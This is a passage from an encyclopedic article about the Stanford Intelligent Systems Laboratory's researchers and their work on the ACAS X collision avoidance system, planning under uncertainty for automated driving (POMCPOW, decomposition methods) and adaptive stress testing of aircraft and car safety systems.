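# Researchers and Alumni of the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory

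## The laboratory and the problems its researchers worked on

The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL) is a research group in Stanford University's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. It began in January 2014 under Mykel Kochenderfer, who had joined the faculty in 2013. An undated profile from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) lists him as the laboratory's director. SISL's members study how machines should make decisions when their surroundings or future events are uncertain, and how engineers can check such machines before people depend on them. The laboratory's home page lists air traffic control and unmanned aircraft as particular interests and links to a documentary about its first ten years. Its students come from computer science and mechanical engineering as well as aeronautics.

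Kochenderfer brought the subject from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs for the US government. He was on its technical staff from 2006 to 2013, according to the course biography *Dr. Mykel Kochenderfer*, and stayed on as a consultant. He worked there on air traffic models and collision avoidance, and according to Stanford University this early work led to the ACAS X program. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tell them how to avoid it. Much of what the Stanford laboratory's members later built grew out of ACAS X or was first tested on it.

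The laboratory's researchers have worked on two questions. The first is how a system can choose good actions, given a model of the world and of what its designers want. This work includes software for planning under uncertainty and studies of automated driving. The second is how to find out whether a finished system is safe, including by searching for likely failures in simulation and checking neural networks mathematically. Kochenderfer wrote a textbook on the first question, *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), with Tim Wheeler and Kyle Wray, and one on the second, *Algorithms for Validation* (2026), with Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss.

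### States, policies and beliefs

The basic model for the first question is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action moves the world from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the decision maker always knows the current state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

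Real sensors are noisy, and they cannot measure some things that matter, such as another driver's intentions. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models decisions made with this incomplete information. The decision maker receives only observations, whose probabilities depend on the hidden state, and keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the system's possible states. A policy for a POMDP gives an action for every belief.

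Suppose an automated car holds a belief of 0.2 that the driver in the next lane is aggressive. The driver then cuts in, which an aggressive driver does with probability 0.6 and any other driver with probability 0.1. The probability that the driver is aggressive and cuts in is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the probability that the driver is not aggressive and cuts in is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The new belief is the first number's share of the total, 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6. A second cut-in would raise it to 0.9. If the driver had stayed in lane the first time, the belief would have fallen from 0.2 to 0.1.

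A driver's temperament does not change from one second to the next, so this update needs only Bayes' rule. When the state does change, as an aircraft's position does, the update must first account for that change and then apply Bayes' rule to the new observation. The new belief b′(s′) is proportional to O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), where the sum runs over the old states s, T is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, and O is the probability of observing o.

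### From an encounter to a table of scores

ACAS X is meant to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which US rules require on large turbine-powered aircraft. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews both. The review comes from inside the project. Three of its six authors are at Stanford and three are at Lincoln Laboratory, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supported the work.

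TCAS follows hand-written rules. It extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines and issues an alert if they will soon pass too close to each other. To choose an instruction, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond, and selects the direction that leaves more vertical space. It then picks the mildest instruction in that direction that still gives the required separation. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both carry it and both crews comply.

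Problems arise when people don't behave as projected. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory. The rules also produced more nuisance alerts as traffic grew denser. Engineers found the rules hard to fix because a small change to one could shift the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that were difficult to predict.

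ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers that engineers compute in advance. They first model the encounter as an MDP. In the versions that give vertical instructions, a state has five parts: the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the advisory now in force, and the time left until they lose horizontal separation. The last variable summarizes all the horizontal geometry, which a climb or descent cannot change. Using a single variable for this keeps the table much smaller, because each additional variable multiplies the number of states.

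The actions are to issue one of the available advisories or no advisory. The designers model the transitions by assuming that the other aircraft accelerates at random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones, and that the pilot responds after a random delay. The rewards are all penalties, very large for a collision and much smaller for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Without the small penalties, the best policy would be to alert constantly. To set their sizes, the designers have to judge how much disturbance to pilots a given reduction in risk is worth, which they can't determine by calculation.

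The solution method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of possible collision. At that last step the score of each state is known. One step earlier, the computer takes each state and each action, looks up the probabilities of the states that might follow, and averages their scores:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the immediate reward, the sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The computer repeats this for every state at that time step, then moves back another step, and continues until the table has a score for every pair of state and action.

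The resulting policy sometimes withholds an advisory when one might seem necessary. In a simplified version with three choices (climb, descend or no advisory), the best action just before a collision can be to issue no advisory, because neither maneuver could prevent it. Waiting can also be best when both aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude but still some way apart, because the intruder may yet drift above or below and an early advisory might send the pilot the wrong way.

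In flight, ACAS X looks up scores in the table, but the exact state is uncertain, so the tracking software supplies a belief, which is a set of weighted samples of possible states. ACAS X averages each action's scores over the belief and takes the action with the highest average, a method called QMDP. As an invented example, suppose a descent scores −1 if the intruder is slightly above and −40 if it is slightly below, a climb scores the reverse, and no advisory scores −12 either way. If the belief is evenly split, climbing and descending both average −20.5, so ACAS X issues no advisory. If the belief puts 0.8 on "above", descending averages −8.8, so ACAS X advises a descent.

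QMDP is an approximation that scores each action as though all uncertainty about the state would vanish at the next step, so it assigns no value to gathering information. This has little effect here because new surveillance data arrive whatever the pilot does, but it can lead to much worse decisions in other problems.

A few requirements don't fit the MDP well, so ACAS X handles them by adding penalties during the lookup, for instance to discourage descents close to the ground. These penalties also keep two equipped aircraft from choosing the same direction. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Climb", and the other aircraft's system then heavily penalizes climbing. With several intruders, ACAS X scores each action by its worst result against any of them and picks the action with the best score.

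The table can be large, and its size depends on how finely the designers divide the state space. Kyle Julian and others tried replacing the table for ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, with a neural network that uses less memory.

### Whether the finished system is safe

A policy is optimal only for the model used to compute it. If real pilots respond more slowly than assumed, or real intruders turn more sharply, aircraft can still collide even when the table is exactly right for that model. Answering the second question therefore requires evidence from outside the MDP.

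Engineers get most of their evidence about the safety of collision avoidance systems from simulation. For ACAS X they used an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near one another, which researchers had fitted to nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. The model draws a random starting situation and moves both aircraft forward step by step. Engineers usually measure the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The risk ratio is that probability with the system divided by the probability without it. The factor of 62 for TCAS would correspond to a risk ratio of roughly 0.016. Katz and colleagues give no matching figure for ACAS X, so their review provides weaker support for any particular gain in safety than for the claim that its design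 handles uncertainty better and produces fewer unnecessary alerts.

Rare failures take a lot of computation to study by simulation. If a near collision has a probability of one in a billion, a billion simulated encounters will produce about one. Researchers can steer the simulation towards dangerous encounters and then correct the probability estimate to account for this. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely way for the system to fail, without estimating how often it fails. For new aircraft types, researchers may not have enough data to build a good encounter model, so they have to supplement the data with expert opinion.

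During the development of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, flight tests revealed problems that the simulations had missed. The team flew 279 scripted encounters and used the results to correct both the simulation tools and the system. A nine-month evaluation across the United States then showed that the traffic alerts and tracking software needed further changes. Tuning the logic alone took 15 months of alternating between simulation and adjustment.

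### How far regulators have accepted it

Two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, first agree on a minimum performance standard. For ACAS X, this includes the algorithm, written in the programming language Julia. The FAA then issues a technical standard order for equipment manufacturers and an advisory circular that explains how to show that an installation is airworthy. A manufacturer that meets the requirements gets a certificate for a specific type of aircraft. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, introduced provisions for ACAS X in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, applicable from 3 November 2022.

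ACAS Xa is the furthest along. RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2024) presents it as a drop-in replacement for TCAS, with the same advisories, so that pilots need no additional training. Its current standard dates from June 2023, and an FAA order covers it. The FAA's (2026) status report for June 2026 listed the advisory circular as still pending, with an estimated completion date of April 2027.

The standard for ACAS Xu came out in December 2020, but the FAA (2026) did not sign the order listed for it until 26 February 2026. The agency expects to finish that circular in June 2028. RTCA has also completed a standard for small drones, ACAS sXu.

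The remaining version, ACAS Xr, is for helicopters and other aircraft that take off vertically. In January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington. TCAS performed as intended, according to Katz and colleagues, who take the accident as evidence of the need for Xr. A year later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026), which investigates US accidents, recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS and order retrofits for existing ones. It also recommended requiring Xr on all rotorcraft in the busiest controlled airspace once the Xr standard is published. The FAA has to decide whether to act on these recommendations. EUROCAE opened the draft Xr standard for comment on 23 March (*Open Consultation for ED-354*, 2026), and in June the FAA still listed the standard as in work.

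### Ten researchers and their ties to the laboratory

Of the ten researchers below, eight were doctoral students at Stanford, one was a visiting scholar and one collaborated with SISL from a government laboratory.

- Zachary Sunberg was a doctoral student; the University of Colorado Boulder dates his Stanford Ph.D. to 2018.
- Tim Wheeler was a doctoral student.
- Maxime Bouton was a doctoral student.
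- Kyle Wray came as a visiting scholar, with a doctorate from the University of Massachusetts.
- Ritchie Lee worked with the group from NASA's Ames Research Center, as an outside collaborator.
- Mark Koren was a doctoral student.
- Anthony Corso was a doctoral student and then a postdoctoral researcher.
- Kyle Julian was a doctoral student.
- Sydney Katz was a doctoral student and then a postdoctoral researcher.
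- Robert Moss was a doctoral student, and a co-author of a 2019 paper on ACAS Xu.

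## Planning under uncertainty and automated driving: Sunberg, Wheeler, Bouton and Wray

The ACAS X table is practical because its designers reduced an encounter between two aircraft to five variables. On a busy road, a car may have ten vehicles nearby, each with a position, a speed and a driver of unknown temperament, which produces far too many combinations for a table. Sunberg instead planned online, meaning that the computer works out its next action while driving and considers only the situations it could soon reach. Bouton also planned online at first, but then, like Wray, he split the scene into small problems, one for each road user, and combined their solutions.

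### Shared software for decision problems

Much of this work ran on POMDPs.jl, an open-source framework in the Julia language that Maxim Egorov, Sunberg, Edward Balaban, Wheeler, Jayesh Gupta and Kochenderfer introduced in *POMDPs.jl* (2017). The framework centers on an interface, an agreed set of functions that describe how a decision problem's state changes, what the sensors report and what reward follows. A solver calls these functions to compute a policy, and a simulator calls them to run the policy and add up its rewards. A researcher can therefore write a problem once and try several solvers on it, or test a new solver on problems that other people have already described.

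Sunberg built his planning experiments on POMDPs.jl, and Bouton used it for problems as different as pedestrian crossings and fishing quotas. Sunberg's undated *Curriculum Vitae*, which includes papers up to 2024, lists 33 direct contributors, 44 dependent packages and about 430 downloads a month for the package. The dependent packages are probably the best sign of real use, since their developers need the interface to keep working.

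### Tree search when no observation repeats

Online planners for POMDPs usually search a tree. Starting from the current belief, the planner draws a possible state, tries an action, simulates the next state and observation, and continues to some depth. Each action and each observation is a branch. After many such simulations the planner has an average total reward for each action. To decide which action to simulate next, it takes the one with the highest value of

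Q(h, a) + c √(log N(h) / N(h, a))

Here h is the history of actions and observations leading to that point in the tree, and Q is the average reward so far. N(h) counts the visits to that point, N(h, a) counts the times the planner has tried action a there, and c sets how much it explores. POMCP, a widely used planner from 2010, works this way.

The averages are only useful if many simulations pass through the same branches. When an observation is a real number, such as a measured distance, two simulations almost never produce the same value. Each simulation therefore creates a new branch, and the tree never gets deeper than one layer.

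In *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017) first tried limiting the number of branches. Under a rule called progressive widening, a point the planner has visited N times may have only about kN^α branches. With the values Sunberg later used for driving, k = 4.5 and α = 0.1, a point with 1,000 visits may have about nine. Once a point reaches its limit, the planner reuses an earlier observation, so the tree can grow deeper.

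Even so, each observation branch contains only the state that generated it, so after the first step the planner plans as if the state were known exactly. Sunberg and Kochenderfer proved that running the planner longer does not fix this, because a slightly modified version converges to the QMDP scores. As with ACAS X, those scores give no value to gathering information.

Their new planner, POMCPOW, keeps the limit and adds weights. When a simulation arrives at an observation branch, POMCPOW adds the simulated state to that branch, weighted by how likely the state was to produce the observation. It then draws a state from the branch in proportion to the weights and continues from there. Suppose a branch represents a measured distance of 5 meters and the sensor's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 meter. A simulated state at 5.5 meters then gets about 6.5 times the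 weight of one at 7 meters. Frequently visited branches accumulate more states and so represent the belief in more detail. However, the designer must supply a formula for the likelihood of each observation, whereas POMCP needs only a simulator.

The same paper introduced PFT-DPW, which applies the same two repairs but carries a fixed number of weighted states through the tree. Twenty states were enough in the paper's experiments.

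One of the tests, Light Dark, isolates the value of information. The planner moves along a line and earns a reward of 100 for stopping at zero. It loses 100 for stopping anywhere else and 1 for each step. Its position readings are accurate only near 10, so it should go there first to find out where it is, then go to zero. In another test, a submarine hunts an enemy. Active sonar locates the target but also alerts it, which cuts the chance of a hit to 60%. The mean rewards below come from runs with one second of computation per step.

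| Planner | Light Dark | Submarine hunt | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 69.2 | 30.9 |
| PFT-DPW | 57.2 | 77.4 | 21.4 |
| QMDP | −6.4 | 28.0 | not run |
| POMCP with widening but no weights | −7.3 | 28.3 | 29.6 |
| DESPOT, an earlier planner | −6.8 | 26.8 | 36.0 |
| POMCP with observations grouped into bins | 61.1 | 28.0 | not run |

In the first two tests, the planners without weights score about the same as QMDP, as the proof suggests. Grouping observations into bins is the best method when each observation is a single reading, but it fails in the submarine hunt, where each observation contains eight. DESPOT scores highest at lane changing, where the car learns about other drivers simply by watching them. POMCPOW's advantage is therefore clearest when the planner has to give up some reward to get information.

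### What has been proved

POMCPOW worked in these tests before anyone had shown that weighting states was sound. Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg proved this for a simpler planner called POWSS in *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces* (2019, published as a conference paper in 2020). POWSS weights states in the same way but explores every branch instead of concentrating on promising ones. The chance that its scores are badly wrong shrinks as C^D × e^(−tC), where C is the number of simulated states in each belief, D is the depth of the tree, and t depends on the problem and the accuracy required.

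The exponential eventually dominates, but only with enough states. In an invented example with D = 3 and t = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the expression is about 45 with 100 states, which is too large to be a useful bound on a probability. With 500 states it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The proof assumes a finite set of actions, bounded rewards and a fixed number of steps. It also assumes that no observation is vastly more likely under one course of events than on average, which extremely precise sensors can violate. POWSS is far too slow for anything but toy problems.

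Lim, Becker and colleagues reached a more general result in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022; journal version 2023). They treated a set of C weighted states as a single state of an ordinary MDP, and bounded the gap between the best scores in that MDP and in the original POMDP. A planner designed for MDPs can then solve the POMDP and keep its guarantees, though each simulated step takes roughly C times as much computation. The bound does not depend directly on the number of possible states or observations, which matters because both are infinite in most physical problems. Sparse-PFT, a simple planner built this way, was competitive with leading planners on five benchmarks.

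POMCPOW still has no proof of its own, because the theorem assumes that each belief has a fixed number of states, while POMCPOW adds states to its beliefs as it searches. On problems with continuous actions, the VOMCPOW planner from Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg's *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) outperformed POMCPOW in several simulations.

### What a car gains by judging other drivers

Sunberg's main driving study, *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020), measures how much an automated car gains by inferring whether nearby drivers are timid or aggressive. In the simulations, the car must cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within 1,000 meters. It has the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle but must estimate the drivers' dispositions from how they drive.

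The simulated drivers follow two standard traffic models, one for lane changes and one for speed. The speed model sets a driver's acceleration to

ā [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g*/g)²]

plus a little noise, where ā is the driver's maximum acceleration, v is the current speed, v₀ the desired speed, g the gap to the car ahead and g* the gap the driver wants. The exponent δ controls how acceleration tapers off near the desired speed. When neither car is closing on the other, g* is a minimum distance plus a time gap multiplied by the speed. At 30 meters per second, a timid driver in the study wants 64 meters and an aggressive one 30. A car that watches how closely someone follows can therefore learn a good deal about that person.

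All the planners use the same tree search but differ in what they assume about drivers' dispositions. One treats every driver as average. Another treats dispositions as random noise that changes at each step, so it never learns them. A third estimates each driver's disposition and plans as if the estimate were exact. The fourth is QMDP, and the fifth, POMCPOW, accounts for uncertainty further into the future than QMDP does. A planner that is given every driver's disposition provides an upper bound on performance.

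Sunberg and Kochenderfer measured how often the car reached its target lane and how often an unsafe event occurred, meaning that any vehicle braked harder than 4 meters per second squared or slowed below 15 meters per second. They tested five penalties for unsafe events, with 5,000 simulations for each planner at each penalty, so they could compare the planners without first deciding how much weight to give safety. Compared with the first two planners, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe events or raised the success rate by 50%. The planner that assumed average drivers often reached the lane but caused many unsafe events, while the one that never learned was safe but never succeeded more than 80% of the time.

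The car needs a more sophisticated planner when drivers are less predictable. If people who follow closely also drive fast and change lanes impolitely, a few observations are enough to infer a driver's other traits, and even a simpler planner that treats its estimate as correct came close to the upper bound on performance. When the traits were independent, POMCPOW beat QMDP, QMDP beat the simpler planner, and all of them stayed well short of the bound. Wrong assumptions about the correlation did little harm. Drivers more extreme than the planner's model allowed for did reduce performance, while allowing for more variety than existed reduced it only slightly, so Sunberg and Kochenderfer recommend erring towards a wide range.

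These numbers come from simulated drivers, which the authors call the study's main weakness. Traffic engineers designed both driver models to reproduce large-scale traffic flow, not the behavior of individuals. The models also make collisions impossible, since every car can always stop in time. The study is good evidence that inferring drivers' dispositions helps when people behave like the models, but it does not estimate how many crashes the method would prevent.

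### More realistic drivers

Wheeler worked on modeling drivers. His 2015 and 2016 papers dealt with probabilistic models of how traffic moves and of the scenes a safety analysis should cover. He also co-wrote *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017), which describes a way to learn driver behavior from recordings instead of writing down rules. One neural network drives, and a second is trained to distinguish its actions from those of real people. Training rewards the first network when the second classifies its actions as human. The driving network also has a memory of earlier moments, which made its behavior closer to the human data.

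The resulting drivers outperformed rule-based controllers and conventional statistical models in highway simulations. They also collided and left the road less often than earlier imitation models. Such failures are common in long simulations, where small errors build up. The laboratory later extended the method to many interacting vehicles. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues trained multiple simulated drivers that share one network's parameters. Sunberg and Kochenderfer said that models learned from data would make their lane-changing results more convincing.

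SISL's driving simulator can accommodate either kind of driver. *AutomotiveDrivingModels.jl*, a Julia package for two-dimensional road simulation, dates from November 2014, according to its catalogue entry on Ecosyste.ms. In the laboratory's later simulator, according to SISL's documentation, a driver model is any program that receives the current scene and returns an action. The model can also give a probability for each action, so a researcher can check what probability it assigns to a real driver's action.

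### Turning at an intersection without signals

*Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (2017), by Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer, describes a planner for a car waiting to turn left or right through moving traffic at a T-junction without traffic lights. Every quarter of a second, the car chooses between braking hard, braking moderately, holding its speed and accelerating. The planner assumes that each other vehicle is either keeping a constant speed or accelerating steadily, and updates the probability of each from noisy measurements. It uses POMCP with progressive widening, which lacks POMCPOW's weights and so probably undervalues information, although here the car learns mostly by watching.

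Bouton deliberately tested the planner in a traffic simulator whose drivers follow different rules from those it assumes. The main baseline was a rule to go when the nearest car is more than 4.5 seconds away, a threshold he chose because it gave no collisions in 1,000 simulations. A second baseline took random actions.

| Turn and policy | Time to cross | Collisions | Successful crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
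| Right, POMDP planner | 10.65 s | 0% | 100% |
| Right, 4.5-second rule | 10.73 s | 0% | 100% |
| Right, random | 55.59 s | 9.8% | 0.4% |
| Left, POMDP planner | 10.37 s | 0.2% | 99.0% |
| Left, 4.5-second rule | 10.77 s | 0% | 100% |
| Left, random | 34.10 s | 75.7% | 0.1% |

The planner saved less than half a second in these conditions. In denser traffic it saved up to 6.12 seconds on right turns. But on left turns it crashed twice in 1,000 attempts, while the simple rule never crashed, so the overall claim that it outperforms the rule is too strong. The planner also made other drivers brake for longer, because nothing in its reward discouraged this. Bouton and colleagues attribute the crashes to the mismatch between the two driver models, which made predictions 2.5 seconds ahead wrong by an average of 2.15 meters.

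### One small problem for each road user

A crossing full of pedestrians is even harder to plan for than an intersection with several cars. Describing the car and ten pedestrians by position and speed takes 22 variables. In *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018) solved the problem for one pedestrian and reused the solution. For each pedestrian in view, the car looks up the score of every action as though that person were the only one there. It then combines each action's scores by adding them or taking the lowest.

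The choice of method can change what the car does. In an invented example, accelerating scores 0.9 for each of two pedestrians who are well clear and −0.4 for a third who is stepping into the road, while braking scores 0.4 for each of the three. The first method adds the scores, giving 1.4 for accelerating and 1.2 for braking, so the car accelerates. Taking the lowest score for each action, as ACAS X does with several intruders, gives −0.4 for accelerating and 0.4 for braking, so the car brakes.

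This method, called utility decomposition, needs only one lookup per person, so the work grows in step with the number of people. Its weakness is that each score assumes the car will go on to act for that person's sake alone, which it won't. Bouton therefore added a correction:

Q(s, a) ≈ Σ Qᵢ(sᵢ, a) + δ(s, a)

Qᵢ is the score for road user i alone, and δ is a neural network that takes the whole scene as input. The network learns by reinforcement learning, through trial and error in simulation, while the original scores stay fixed. It should have less to learn than a network trained from scratch if the combined scores are already roughly right.

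The paper's clearest numbers come from a fishing problem, in which a commissioner sets catch limits for ten boats that share one stock. Each boat has four possible limits, which makes over a million combinations. Adding up the single-boat solutions scored 12.62, barely better than the 12.47 from always allowing every boat 30% of its local fish. The correction raised this to 13.9, compared with 13.7 for networks trained on the full problem from the start. Both methods used 160,000 training samples in total, so the gain is real but small. In a second test, a car approached a crosswalk partly hidden by an obstacle. Bouton's *Utility Decomposition for Planning under Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving* (2018) reports that the correction reduced collisions and made the car's path more efficient, although the simulated pedestrians changed speed at random and ignored the car.

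None of this guarantees safety, which Bouton named as an open problem. His follow-up, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019), added a model checker, which uses a formal model to enforce safety limits on the learned policy's actions. The paper also used neural networks to estimate where hidden vehicles might be.

Wray had already broken driving into small problems in a different way. His 2017 method, MODIA, was joint work with his doctoral adviser, Shlomo Zilberstein, and with Witwicki. It assigns each road user the car meets its own small POMDP, solved in advance. Each POMDP recommends an action, and an arbitrator picks the recommended action that ranks highest in a fixed ordering. If stopping ranks first, for instance, a single recommendation to stop overrides any number to proceed.

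Bouton and colleagues objected that the arbitrator ignores the scores behind the recommendations. A recommendation to stop has the same influence whether stopping scores only slightly better than the alternatives or is the only way to avoid a certain collision. However, a fixed ordering is easy to inspect and doesn't require scores from different problems to share a scale. Bouton's crosswalk experiment didn't include MODIA, so it doesn't show which approach drives better. Wray's approach has come closer to use on real roads. His *Biography* says Nissan's autonomous vehicles use his models and algorithms, though it gives no performance figures.

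### Textbooks and later careers

Wheeler and Kochenderfer wrote *Algorithms for Optimization* (2019) for engineers who need to find the best design under constraints. The 500-page book covers topics from derivatives and local search to conflicting objectives and approximate models of computationally demanding simulations. Wheeler gave a talk on how they produced its figures and typeset its code in Julia. While at Stanford, Wray co-wrote *Algorithms for Decision Making* with them.

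After his doctorate, Sunberg spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher with Claire Tomlin at the University of California, Berkeley. In January 2020 he became an assistant professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, the post his curriculum vitae still lists. He and Tomlin jointly supervised Michael Lim, the doctoral student who was first author of the optimality papers. In 2024 Sunberg won a CAREER award, a National Science Foundation grant for early-career faculty. It provides about $600,000 until 2029 for online planning in games where the players have incomplete information. Unlike a traffic model, an opponent in a game can respond to the planner's strategy, which changes the problem considerably. The Office of Naval Research is also funding his share of a related project on deception, with support running until 2028.

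Wray interned at Nissan's Silicon Valley research center while at the University of Massachusetts and joined the company full-time in June 2019. In 2020, his dissertation won a best-dissertation award from ICAPS, a conference on automated planning. In August 2022 he became a director of engineering at Robust AI, which makes mobile robots, and led its fleet coordination team. His undated biography, which includes news up to September 2024, describes that job as a past one and lists no later employer.

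In 2019 Wheeler was a software engineer at Kitty Hawk, working on autonomous flying cars, according to the speaker page *Tim Wheeler* on pretalx. His undated forum profile lists electric aircraft that take off vertically, robotics and decision making under uncertainty as his current work, but doesn't name a company.

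## Searching for likely failures in simulation: Lee, Koren and Corso

Sunberg and Bouton tested their planners by counting bad outcomes in random simulations, but aircraft collision avoidance systems fail so rarely that this method gives engineers few failures to study. Lee, Kochenderfer and others introduced adaptive stress testing (AST) in 2015 to test ACAS X. AST searches for the most likely sequence of events that makes a system fail. Koren adapted it to automated cars, and Corso worked on making the failures it finds more useful to designers.

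### How the search works

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, describes a simulator that contains the system under test and a model of its surroundings. Anything random in those surroundings, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next step, is called a disturbance. In AST, a search algorithm chooses each disturbance, rather than the computer drawing it at random as in an ordinary simulation. The simulator then advances one step, the system reacts, and the simulator returns how likely the disturbance was and whether the system has failed. Over many runs, the algorithm learns which disturbances lead to failure. AST is a form of black-box testing because the algorithm doesn't need access to the system's internal workings.

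The algorithm tries to maximize its total reward over a run. The reward has three cases:

- log p(x | s) at each step before the end
- R_E if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one

Here p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s, R_E is a nonnegative constant, and d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Adding up these rewards therefore ranks failures by their joint probability.

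Suppose two sequences of three disturbances both make a system fail. The first has probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.005. The second has 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.0081. The second failure is more likely, even though it contains the least likely disturbance. With natural logarithms and R_E = 0, the two sequences score −5.30 and −4.82, so the search ranks the second higher.

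A harmless run must score worse than either of these failures. If all three of its disturbances have probability 0.9 and it ends with a miss distance of 300, it scores about −300.3. With a miss distance of 1, it would score about −1.3, better than both failures, and the search would favor a likely near miss over a failure. Designers therefore need a large R_E or, as in Koren's work, a large fixed penalty for every run that ends without a failure.

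### Stress testing ACAS X

Lee was on the ACAS X validation team, which received prototypes from the FAA as compiled programs. The programs' internal state was inaccessible, so the search could not save an encounter halfway through and try several continuations. Instead, Lee and colleagues had the search choose seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. The same seed always produces the same random draws, so replaying a list of seeds from the beginning recreates an encounter exactly. The search method was Monte Carlo tree search with progressive widening, as in Sunberg's planners, except that each branch was a seed.

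The simulated pilots obeyed every advisory, responding five seconds after the first one and three seconds after any change. The search controlled how they flew the rest of the time. It found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 simulations per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 per encounter. Lee and colleagues also ran random simulations of two-aircraft encounters for the same computing time and found no near mid-air collisions.

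The search picks the worst disturbances it can find, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In almost six million random encounters from the same encounter model, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision about 1.7 times in 10,000. A search that finds no failure also doesn't show that an encounter is safe, since it may have missed one.

Several of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. In one, ACAS X advised a pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. ACAS X then reversed the advisory, but too late. Other failures involved very sharp turns or pilots who first flew against the advisory. In some, a level aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. Alerting earlier could prevent some of these collisions but would also cause more unnecessary alerts.

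The three-aircraft tests exposed a clearer design fault. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and an aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go around it. In some failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so none gained vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

Such results depend on how realistic the simulator is. This one had perfect sensors and left out the traffic alerts that normally warn pilots before an advisory, so it probably made sudden blunders look too likely. Its simulated pilots obeyed their advisories, which ruled out accidents like the one at Überlingen, where a crew went against its advisory.

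### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

TCAS already worked well, so engineers also needed to find encounters in which ACAS X would fail and TCAS would not. To find them, Lee and colleagues used differential adaptive stress testing, which runs two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one for each system. The reward treats ACAS X as before but reverses the signs for TCAS, so a TCAS failure subtracts R_E and a wide miss increases the reward. It also adds the log-probabilities from both simulators. The reward is highest for likely encounters in which ACAS X fails while TCAS keeps the aircraft far apart.

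They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. Of those 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. When they reversed the roles of the two systems, 39 runs contained a near collision with TCAS but not with ACAS X. The 28 runs came from 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22, so many of the failures are probably variations on one another.

Both counts favor ACAS X, but random simulation provides better evidence of how much safer it is. Lee and colleagues cite results from MIT Lincoln Laboratory in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS, depending on the set of encounters. It also cut the number of alerts by 52% in a separate set.

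The differential search is more useful for showing what designers gave up. ACAS X tends to alert late, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, two aircraft were closing vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second, when ACAS X issued level-off advisories. The aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond, and ACAS X then strengthened the advisories in the same direction, which brought them back together. With TCAS, the same encounter produced no advisory and the aircraft passed safely. TCAS had trouble with reversals. In one head-on encounter, its instructions and the pilots' delays made the aircraft cross in altitude three times before the near collision.

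### From aircraft to crosswalks

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) tested a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at about 25 miles per hour. They built the test on Wheeler's driving simulator. The car followed the same speed model as Sunberg's simulated drivers, modified to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. It ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the curb. The researchers acknowledged that this was unsafe, but they were testing the search, not proposing a way to drive.

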